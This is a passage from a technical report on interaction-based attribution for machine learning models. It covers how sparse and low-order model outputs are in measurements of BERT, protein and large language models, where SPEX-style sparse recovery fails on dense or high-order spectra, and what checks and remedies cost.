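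The method by Gorji and colleagues had the largest errors on most of the models. These errors are weak evidence of how well it performs in its intended use, because the benchmark limited the number of queries for each prediction, while the method is meant to reuse one large transform across many predictions.

OddSHAP had the best average rank, but RegressionMSR did slightly better on both neural networks. The benchmark has the same limits as ProxySHAP's, because the other six models were boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based search, and the two networks had only 14 and 16 features.

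The results also show that truncation can cause large errors in Shapley values. FFD-RD, a competitor that uses a fixed set of masks, assumes that there are no interactions of five or more features. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the Cancer model, but 35 times OddSHAP's on the film reviews and 41 times on the images.

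## How sparse and low-order real model outputs are

Sparse recovery works only if a few interactions account for most of a model's output, and the algorithms that suit long prompts also need those interactions to be low-order. A function can have one property without the other. A parity of 50 words has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, of order 50. A majority vote of 101 words has about 64% of its energy in single-word terms, yet half of its 2^101 coefficients are nonzero. The best evidence on real models comes from measurements that assume neither property.

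### Complete spectra of short inputs

With up to about 20 features, an analyst can run the model on every mask and compute every coefficient. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues did this for ten inputs in each of three tasks. Boosted trees diagnosed breast cancer from 20 measurements, one BERT variant classified film reviews of 17 to 19 words, and another answered multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences. In every task, a few thousand Möbius coefficients were enough for an R² close to 1.

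A few thousand is well under 1% of the million coefficients in the first task, but around a tenth of those in the last. It is also more than the number of pairs and triples:

| Task | Features | All sets | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosis | 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 1,351 | 6,196 |
| Film reviews | 18 (typical) | 262,144 | 172 | 988 | 4,048 |
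| Multiple choice | 15 | 32,768 | 121 | 576 | 1,941 |

Finding the best ANDs for a surrogate of a given size is a hard combinatorial problem, so Kang and colleagues added sets from smallest to largest and fitted the weights by least squares. A list of a few thousand sets built this way contains every pair and triple and many sets of four. The experiment is therefore good evidence of low order but weaker evidence of sparsity. Many sets on the list may have no real effect, and a better selection might be much shorter.

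Low order is still a substantial finding. If the outputs were random numbers, a fit using all sets of up to four features would give an R² of only about 0.06 with 15 features and 0.006 with 20. But the cancer model's low order is partly a result of its design. A tree of depth six can't contribute an interaction of more than six features to the model's log-odds, and boosting only adds trees together. The measured output was a probability, which is a nonlinear function of the log-odds, so it can still contain some higher-order terms.

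Results for protein language models are more mixed. *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models* (Tsui and Aghazadeh, 2024) computed 228 complete Walsh–Hadamard transforms of ESM2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids. Each transform covered ten positions in a protein, or 13 in one case, and each position could hold its original amino acid or one randomly chosen substitute.

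| Protein | Share of coefficients above a threshold | Average order, weighted by energy |
|---|---|---|
| TP53 (a tumour suppressor) | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.1 |
| GFP (a fluorescent protein) | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1.8 ± 0.5 |
| GB1 (a small binding domain) | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1.8 ± 0.3 |

Both measures cover only sets of up to five positions. By this count, the spectra of GFP and GB1 are dense, although most of their energy is at low orders. Since the average order is 1.8, interactions of three or more positions hold at most 40% of the energy. The results also depend on which substitutes the analyst allows. With different substitutes at the same positions, the share of large coefficients varied by 65% of its mean.

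The threshold makes these shares hard to compare. It is the variance of the coefficients divided by a constant, so it has different units from the coefficients. Rescaling the model's scores would therefore change the share, and part of the difference between the proteins could come from the scale of their scores.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026) addresses the related question of whether models reproduce the interactions found in laboratory measurements. It reports that neural models recovered the measured first- and second-order coefficients much better than a linear baseline did, but that recovery was weaker and more variable at orders three and four. Low-order structure may be easier for models to learn, or measurement error may hide the smaller high-order coefficients.

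### Energy by order in longer inputs

When an input is too long for a complete transform, an analyst can still fit every interaction up to a chosen order without assuming that the spectrum is sparse. The best such fit keeps exactly the Fourier coefficients up to that order, so each extra order raises R² by the share of energy at that order.

*SPEX* (Kang et al.) reports R² for fits of orders one to four, where the number of sets made the fit feasible. The table shows the average R² values as percentages of energy.

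| Inputs | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 84 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 75 | 18 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 68 | 22 | – | – | 10 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 16 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 49 | 17 | 6 | – | 28 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 45 | 14 | – | – | 41 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29 | 24 | – | – | 47 |

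The remainder is the energy above the highest order fitted, plus some estimation error. That error should be small in most rows, but it could matter for HotpotQA prompts of 16 to 31 sentences, where the longest prompts required estimating nearly 5,000 weights from 21,504 masks.

Model outputs on film reviews are clearly low-order. Outputs on question-answering tasks are much less so, with more than 40% of the energy in interactions among three or more features when the input has 32 to 63 features. Even for the shortest HotpotQA prompts, where the queries could cover almost every mask, interactions of up to four sentences left 16% unexplained. Outputs on the multiple-choice passages in *Learning to Understand*, which were of similar length, looked much simpler, perhaps because the answer is usually in one sentence, while HotpotQA questions combine several. The model and the type of output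 also differed, so the task may not be the only cause.

The unexplained 16% could come from a few strong high-order interactions or from small irregularities spread over thousands of coefficients. A complete transform would show which, and for prompts of up to 14 sentences it takes fewer queries than SPEX used.

### What sparse methods can confirm

A sparse method returns a short list of interactions whatever the model is like. With its usual settings, SPEX can't return an interaction of more than five features, so the absence of larger ones from its results isn't evidence that the model has none. Kang and colleagues note that only about 10^(−100) percent of possible coefficients are nonzero in their surrogates for long inputs. That figure describes the surrogates, not the model, and any list of a few hundred sets would give a similarly tiny percentage for inputs that long.

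A surrogate can't explain more variation than the energy of the parities it uses, so its R² on new random masks gives a lower bound on their share of the energy. For reviews of more than 1,024 words, SPEX reached an average R² of 0.71 with about 82 coefficients. On average, then, a small set of low-order coefficients holds at least 71% of the energy for these long reviews, regardless of how SPEX found them. The remaining energy could be sparse or dense, and low-order or high-order.

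R² measures how well SPEX predicts new outputs only if the test masks were not used in fitting. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX's budget usually exceeded the number of possible masks, so most test masks had probably already appeared in the fitting data. If so, the R² of 1.00 at that length mostly measures fit to known outputs. SPEX also kept 37% of all possible coefficients on these reviews, which is hardly sparse, though many of those coefficients may be tiny.

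A sparse method can understate the order of a function. Tsui and Aghazadeh ran the q-ary algorithm by Erginbas and colleagues on two regions of GB1, allowing all 20 amino acids at each of ten positions. With 7 million queries out of about 10^13 sequences, the surrogates had an R² of 0.72 and 0.66 and contained no interactions above pairs. Complete transforms for the same regions, with two amino acids per position, put 3% and 10% of the variance at order three or higher. The two calculations cover different sequences, so the comparison is not exact. But Tsui and Aghazadeh give a plausible explanation, that the algorithm loses individual high-order coefficients in the noise because they have little energy.

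A more recent protein study, *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026), reports that the functions used to steer a protein generator are sparse, with most of their spectral variance at low orders. The high R² values support the claim of sparsity, but the measurements used SPEX with a maximum order of five, so the breakdown by order again can't show any variance above order five. Functions that averaged the scores of 64 generated samples usually had a higher R² than functions that took the best score, possibly because a maximum varies more from one batch to the next, and such random variation spreads evenly over all coefficients.

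### Extraction procedures that reward sparsity

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured interactions in several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They pooled the interactions from 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset and sorted them by size. A few were large, and the vast majority were close to zero.

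The experiments used every mask, but only for a small selection of words. The paper argues that fewer than ten text segments are often enough to explain a prediction. Nine segments have only 512 masks, so the results can't show whether a function of 1,000 words is sparse.

Their procedure also favours sparse results. Like Lou and colleagues, they split each output into an AND part and an OR part, which gives about twice as many coefficients as outputs. They choose the split that minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. At least one such split has no more nonzero coefficients than outputs, so about half the coefficients can be zero even if the outputs are random. The procedure can also change each output by up to 1% of the difference between the outputs for the intact and fully masked inputs to make the result sparser. Running the procedure on shuffled outputs would show how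 much of the sparsity comes from the model.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a proof by Ren and others that AND interactions are sparse under three conditions:

- The model has no interactions above some order.
- Its average confidence never falls as the number of kept features grows.
- Its average confidence with fewer features is not too far below its confidence with more.

The first condition assumes limited order, so the proof isn't evidence that order is limited. The second condition fails in the two-word film review example, where the score is 0.2 with neither word, averages −0.8 with only one, and is 1.0 with both.

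The study's main finding is that the spectrum changes during fine-tuning. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled. Later, as the gap between training and test loss grew, many new interactions of this kind appeared. This suggests that overfitted models are less sparse and of higher order. But the choice of basis may exaggerate the effect. In a plain Möbius expansion of ten words, small independent irregularities in the outputs produce positive and negative coefficients whose combined size peaks at order six. A function that becomes slightly rougher could therefore appear to gain many high-order interactions, even if most of its Fourier energy stays at low orders.

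### Why training might favour low orders

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give a theoretical reason why transformers might avoid very high orders. They use average sensitivity, which is the sum of all the features' influences:

average sensitivity = Σ |T| · F(T)², over all T

For a function with outputs of 1 and −1 that averages zero, this is the average order of its terms, weighted by energy. It equals n for a parity of all n inputs and 1 for a function that returns its first input.

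Hahn and Rofin prove that if a highly sensitive transformer's outputs lie between −1 and 1, even a tiny random change to its parameters alters its output on long inputs. The average squared change is at least the average sensitivity divided by 2n, minus a term that is small for wide models. A transformer that computes a long parity is therefore at a very narrow minimum of the training loss, which is probably hard to reach and easy to leave during training.

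The theorem rules out much less than attribution methods need it to. Its lower bound is positive only if the average order grows in proportion to n. An average order of √n, or about 32 for 1,000 words, gives a bound of zero in the limit. Majority votes are in this range, and transformers learn them well, even though majority votes have dense spectra. The theorem also applies only to encoders and only in the limit of long inputs, and it describes the shape of the loss, not the course of training.

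Small-scale experiments support a bias towards low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random yes-or-no functions of ten bits. Across all inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially with few training examples.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the obstacle. If a model computes a parity one bit at a time and records each result, each step has bounded sensitivity, even though the final answer can depend on every bit of the prompt. The argument therefore does not limit the order of an answer that a language model reaches through a long chain of written reasoning.

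Hahn and Rofin also describe work by Abbe and others on a bias towards low-degree functions. When several functions fit the training data, the network tends to learn one with as little energy as possible at high orders. Abbe and colleagues proved this for two simplified kinds of network, but their evidence for transformers came from three example functions.

Related theory covers staircase functions such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each term adds one feature to the previous one. Gradient descent can learn these terms one after another, whereas z₁z₂z₃ alone has no simpler term to learn first. These proofs also cover simplified settings, but they make it plausible that when an interaction has a large coefficient, some of its subsets do too, as in the hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on. They don't imply low order, because a staircase function can have many terms, each adding another feature.

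*SPEX* (Kang and colleagues) also cites *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) as support for sparse, low-order outputs. That work drew random parameters for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and counted how often each function appeared. The common functions all had short descriptions. Its theory gives an upper limit on how often a complex function can appear but doesn't prove that a bias exists, so the evidence for the bias is experimental. A function with a short description also isn't necessarily sparse or low-order. Parity and majority are both easy to describe, but parity has the highest possible order and majority has a dense spectrum.

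These theories concern a network's behaviour over all its inputs, while attribution uses only masked versions of one input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible 20-word texts. Masking one of them gives only about a million inputs, most of them full of placeholder tokens, so an average over all texts puts almost no constraint on the network's behaviour on them. Even for yes-or-no inputs, the average can be misleading. In a majority vote of 101 features, on average about eight features could each change the result on their own. But the number is 51 when the vote is split 51 to 50, which happens for about 16% of inputs, and zero for all the others.

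## What goes wrong when the spectrum is dense or high-order

A sparse method returns a list of interactions even when the model's output has no short, low-order description. The list may leave out most of the output's variation, or it may predict the output well on random masks but poorly on the prompt the user cares about. These two failures have different causes and different signs.

### Too many large coefficients

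A function with few interactions can still exceed the roughly 630 large coefficients that peeling can handle with three hashes of 256 bins.

Suppose a 125-word prompt contains 25 separate groups of five words, and each group adds 1 to the output when all five of its words are present. The Möbius expansion has 25 terms. The Fourier expansion has 776 coefficients, 31 for each group plus one shared constant, or about three per bin. If they spread across the bins like random sets, peeling stalls with roughly four fifths of them unrecovered. With 20 groups there would be 621 coefficients, just under the limit for peeling to succeed.

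SPEX stops when it has recovered every large coefficient, but it also stops when peeling stalls, so a short list of recovered coefficients doesn't show that the spectrum is sparse.

### Many small coefficients

Let the output have variance 1 over random masks, and let E be the energy the surrogate has not explained. A random hash spreads this energy roughly evenly over the 2^b bins, where it acts as noise with a standard deviation of about √(E/2^b), or 0.034 for E = 0.3 and b = 8. A coefficient smaller than this rarely determines the signs of its bin's readings, so the decoder can't identify it.

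If all the missing coefficients are that small, each has energy below E/256, so there must be more than 256 of them, whatever E is. If the decoder needs a coefficient to be twice the noise, the minimum falls to 64.

On the longest film reviews, where E was 0.29, SPEX found about 82 coefficients with a typical size of about 0.09, two to three times the noise level.

Finding a small coefficient is much harder than measuring one the analyst already suspects. A single bin reading averages only 256 outputs, but an estimate of one chosen F(T) can use every query. With 43,008 random masks, the estimate's error is about √(0.3/43,008), or 0.003. Among all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 words, chance alone would produce estimates as large as about 0.013. A pair with a coefficient of 0.02 would stand out in a search of all pairs, although SPEX would probably miss it.

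### Interactions above the order limit

Suppose a parity of six words, one more than SPEX can report at its usual setting, dominates a bin. If its signs are effectively a random string, at most about one such string in 120 is close enough to the signs of a smaller set for the decoder to return that set. The bin-label check would reject nearly all of these false sets. SPEX will therefore usually miss the parity and only rarely report a false set in its place, though soft decoding raises that risk somewhat by trying several strings.

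Misreading is more likely with FASMT, the adaptive Möbius search by Erginbas and colleagues. FASMT assumes that every set has at most d features, so it stops adding features to a set once it has found d. If d is 10 and the true interaction is an AND of 12 words, FASMT returns an AND of ten of them, with the full weight. The two ANDs differ on only three of every 4,096 masks. But if a user deletes one of the two missing words from the intact prompt, the model's output loses the entire term while the surrogate predicts no change.

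### Interactions that random masks rarely show

An AND of ten features is active in one of every 1,024 uniformly random masks, on average. If the AND has a weight of 3 and the rest of the output has a variance of 1, a surrogate that omits only this term still has an R² of about 0.99, but its prediction for the intact prompt is off by three standard deviations. A test with 10,000 fresh masks would include about ten on which the AND is active.

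The error barely shows in R² because R² averages over masks. If N missing coefficients of equal size have total energy E, the typical error at a mask is √E, but their terms can all have the same sign at one mask, which makes the error there √(N·E). The AND has 1,024 coefficients, and their terms all have the same sign whenever all ten words are present.

In a 100-word prompt, the chance that a random mask removes five words or fewer is about 6 × 10^(−23). Suppose a model can answer a question only if at least 90 of the 100 words remain. Only about one mask in 10^17 keeps that many, so the model never answers the question in any feasible sample. A surrogate fitted to that sample describes only how the model behaves when it can't answer.

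In several experiments, a fit worked best for inputs similar to those used to produce it. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) fitted one set of scores with 5% of an image classifier's components removed and another with 10% removed. The 5% scores predicted small removals better, and the 10% scores predicted larger ones better. *Faithful to What?* (2025) used only the middle 80% of the income distribution to fit a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicted house prices. The surrogate's fidelity fell to 0.289 for the poorest tenth but held up for the richest tenth, so the good fit in the middle was no guide to which end would fail.

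### Masks that keep more features

The obvious response is to keep each feature with a probability p above one half. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, did this for CLIP, since heavily masked images become unrecognisable and heavily masked captions ambiguous. They fitted all single features and pairs, with each mask weighted by

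p^|S| · (1 − p)^(n−|S|)

In a test on 1,000 image-caption pairs, each fit was used to choose which parts of the input to remove. The fit with p = 0.7 did better when up to half of the input was removed, and the fit with p = 0.3 did better when more was removed. Changing p requires no extra queries.

This changes what the scores mean. In a surrogate with only single and pair terms, the score of feature i becomes I({i}) + p·Σ I({i,j}), summed over all other features j. At p = 1, this is the effect the surrogate predicts from deleting feature i from the intact input.

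Keeping more features also makes redundancy harder to see. The table compares an AND of ten words with a fact that the prompt repeats in five sentences, any one of which is enough for the right answer.

| How the analyst draws masks | All ten words of the AND present | All five statements of the fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| keep each feature with p = 0.3 | 1 in 169,000 | 1 in 6 |
| p = 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 32 |
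| p = 0.7 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 412 |
| p = 0.9 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| draw the number kept evenly from 0 to n | 1 in 11 | 1 in 6 |

The scheme in the last row, which Thies and colleagues use by default, often shows both effects. Much of the output's variation may come from how many features remain, though, so a surrogate that merely counts them could reach a high R².

Parities are orthogonal only at p = 0.5. We can restore orthogonality at other values of p by replacing each parity with the product of (xᵢ − p)/√(p(1−p)) over the features in its set, where xᵢ is 1 for a kept feature. In this basis, an AND of ten features at p = 0.9 has 59% of its variance in single-feature terms and 30% in pairs. At p = 0.5, only 1% is in single-feature terms. An interaction that looks high-order under uniform masks can therefore look mostly low-order near the intact input.

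Biased masks also help with an isolated parity of five features, which boosted trees miss. At p = 0.9, each of the five has a single-feature coefficient of about 0.25 in magnitude, so a tree has something to split on. More generally, *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that if a function depends on only k of n inputs and each input has its own random bias, about n² samples are enough to learn it, ignoring logarithmic factors. With uniform inputs, the worst case takes about n^(k−1) samples. For 100 features and k = 5, the two counts are 10,000 and 100 million, before constants. The biases need to be random because a function's single-feature effects can vanish at one particular bias.

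SPEX can't use such masks, because its identities require a structured set of masks in which each feature is present half the time. An analyst could instead keep a random 80% of the features in place and run SPEX on the other 20%, so that about 10% of the input is missing at a time. But both features in a given pair would vary in only 4% of runs.

### Votes, probabilities and repeated evidence

A majority vote of 101 words is hard for every method in this report that relies on sparsity. Its single-word coefficients are about 0.08, large enough for SPEX to find, and they hold 64% of the energy. The 166,650 triples hold another 11% of the energy between them, so each has a coefficient of only 0.0008. Lowering the noise in a bin to that level would take b = 20 and 129 million queries. Even recovering all 79 million terms up to order five would give an R² of only about 0.79.

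The Möbius basis is no better, because every set of 51 or more words has a nonzero coefficient. The largest coefficient is about 10^29, although the vote's output is always 0 or 1. The vote meets one of the conditions for sparsity that Lou and colleagues list, since its average output never rises as words are removed. It still isn't sparse, so their limit on order is essential.

The vote can still be described briefly, as counting the words and comparing the count with 50. The spectrum becomes sparse if the analyst can measure the count instead of the outcome. Similarly, a language model's log-odds may be a simple sum even if its probabilities are not.

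Suppose each of ten words doubles the probability of an answer. The log-probability then has 11 nonzero coefficients, counting the constant. The probability itself is a constant times a product of ten factors of the form (1 − zᵢ/3), where zᵢ is −1 for a kept word and +1 for a removed one. Multiplying out the product gives nonzero coefficients on all 1,024 parities, with 59% of the energy in single words and 30% in pairs. If each word quadruples the probability, single words hold only 17% of the energy. A saturated probability, by contrast, is nearly always close to 0 or 1. If many words push it up by similar amounts and the threshold lies in the middle, it behaves like the majority vote.

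Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, explain this effect with an uncertainty principle. They measure how widely a function's energy spreads over its inputs, and how widely it spreads over its coefficients, using entropy. Expressed as effective numbers, the two must satisfy

(effective number of inputs) × (effective number of coefficients) ≥ 2^n

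Exponentials and other steep curves concentrate their energy on a few inputs, which forces the Fourier spectrum to spread out. An AND of ten features is active on 1 in 1,024 masks and needs 1,024 Fourier coefficients, the fewest possible for a function active on that fraction of masks.

Their experiments used simulated proteins with ten positions and two options at each. They applied exponential, sigmoid and cubic curves to a sparse function, then trained neural networks on 256 of the 1,024 values. Networks that minimised squared error ranked the sequences less accurately as the spectrum became denser. Networks trained with a ranking loss, which depends only on which of two outputs is larger, often still ranked them almost perfectly. On measured protein data, the ranking loss gave a higher rank correlation on 14 of 15 tasks, but on four of the 15 it was worse at identifying the best tenth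 of sequences.

One could also use a ranking loss on masked prompts, but the resulting scores would show only the order of the outputs. Converting probabilities to log-odds, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* does, is simpler and preserves the size of the differences between outputs. But it also makes the fit sensitive to differences that don't matter. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million counts about as much as a rise from 3% to 97%.

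Redundancy is a different problem because no change of scale makes repeated evidence additive. If ten sentences state the same fact, a uniformly random mask removes all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. The model answers correctly under every other mask, so a surrogate can fit the output as a constant and assign zero importance to every sentence.

### The worst case

Butler and colleagues note that learning f is exponentially hard without assumptions about its spectrum. Even if f is 0 on every mask the analyst has queried, it could still be 1 on any other mask. Ruling this out takes all 2^n queries.

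Approximation doesn't help if the outputs are unrelated to each other. If there are 20 features and each mask's output is randomly 1 or −1, the 21,504 queries of a SPEX run cover 2% of the masks. Those outputs contain no information about the rest, so the expected R² on new masks is at best zero.

### Checking for a failure

R² on fresh masks is the most useful first check. It is low when peeling stalls, or when much of the energy is in high-order terms or many small coefficients, but it doesn't show which of these is the cause, and a rare interaction barely affects it. Repeating the test with 5%, 10% and 25% of the features removed shows whether the surrogate also works closer to the intact input. A few hundred masks at each level give a rough answer but can miss an effect that appears only when one particular combination of features is removed.

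The same queries can show whether the unexplained energy is low-order. The analyst draws the test masks in pairs. The second mask copies each bit of the first with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws it again at random. Writing r(S) for the surrogate's error and R(T) for the Fourier coefficients of r,

average of r(S)·r(S′) = Σ 0.9^|T| · R(T)², over all T

If the unexplained energy is 0.3 and lies in pairs, the average is about 0.24. For sets of ten it is about 0.10, and for sets of 30 about 0.01. With 5,000 pairs of masks, the sampling error is around 0.004, small enough to distinguish these cases. An average near 0.24 suggests that searching all pairs or increasing the budget would help. An average near zero suggests that the unexplained energy comes from very high-order interactions or from random variation between runs of the model, so more queries probably wouldn't help.

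Running SPEX again with new random labels tests its stability. Coefficients that appear in only one run are often close to the noise level or false. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many coefficients SPEX can detect in total, using the capture-recapture method from ecology. If two runs each find 82 coefficients and share 60, the estimate is 82 × 82/60, or about 112. That is probably too low, because both runs are more likely to find the largest coefficients. Comparing runs also can't reveal interactions that every run must miss, such as a parity of six words, and the second run doubles the computation.

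An analyst can test each reported interaction directly by running all 2^t combinations of keeping and removing its t features, with everything else intact. This takes four queries for a pair and 32 for a set of five. If the result disagrees with the reported coefficient F(T), the coefficient isn't necessarily wrong, because F(T) is an average over contexts and the intact prompt is only one of them. To check the average, the analyst can multiply the output on each of 10,000 fresh random masks by the parity of T and average the products. This estimates F(T) to within about 0.01 when the output has a variance of 1 and a mean near zero. Neither test can find an interaction that is missing from the list.

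### What the remedies cost

More bins help with both crowding and small coefficients. The table uses 1,000 features, three hashes, t = 5 and an unexplained energy of 0.3.

| b | Bins per hash | Noise in each bin | Large coefficients that peeling can handle | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.034 | 630 | 43,008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.017 | 2,500 | 172,032 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.009 | 10,000 | 688,128 |

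Halving the noise takes four times as many queries. That is affordable for a small classifier but rarely for a large language model.

Raising t from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the queries, to 85,248, and lets SPEX report sets of up to ten features, but the main benefit may be for smaller sets. If each sign has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, the chance of recovering a set of five rises from 28% to about 96%, because the decoder can now tolerate five wrong signs. The chance of recovering a set of ten is only 8%, because all 110 signs must be right.

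Changing the basis can take far fewer queries when the function consists of ANDs. For the 25 groups of five words, the FASMT formula gives about 580 queries, ignoring constants, while SPEX with enough bins would take 62,976. But FASMT requires exact outputs, no cancellation and no small separate effects.

Another approach is to estimate what the surrogate missed and add it back, as in ProxySHAP's correction step. Under the n^(k−1) rule of Thies and colleagues, triples among 100 features require well over 10,000 queries. In their tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction helped with pairs as the budget grew, but for higher orders it could increase the error in medium-sized problems even with large budgets.

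Adaptive queries are most useful near the intact input. Deleting each of 1,000 words in turn takes 1,001 queries, including one for the full prompt. If the output depends on an AND of ten words, deleting any one of them removes the whole effect, so all ten words show large effects. The analyst can then test all 16,384 combinations of the 14 words with the largest effects, keeping the rest of the prompt in place. This gives the exact spectrum of those words in the context that matters to the user, and takes less than half as many queries as SPEX. However, the two stages must run in sequence, and the shortlist leaves out words that matter only when others are missing. Deleting groups of similar sentences together can recover some of these words, if the analyst can guess which sentences repeat each other.
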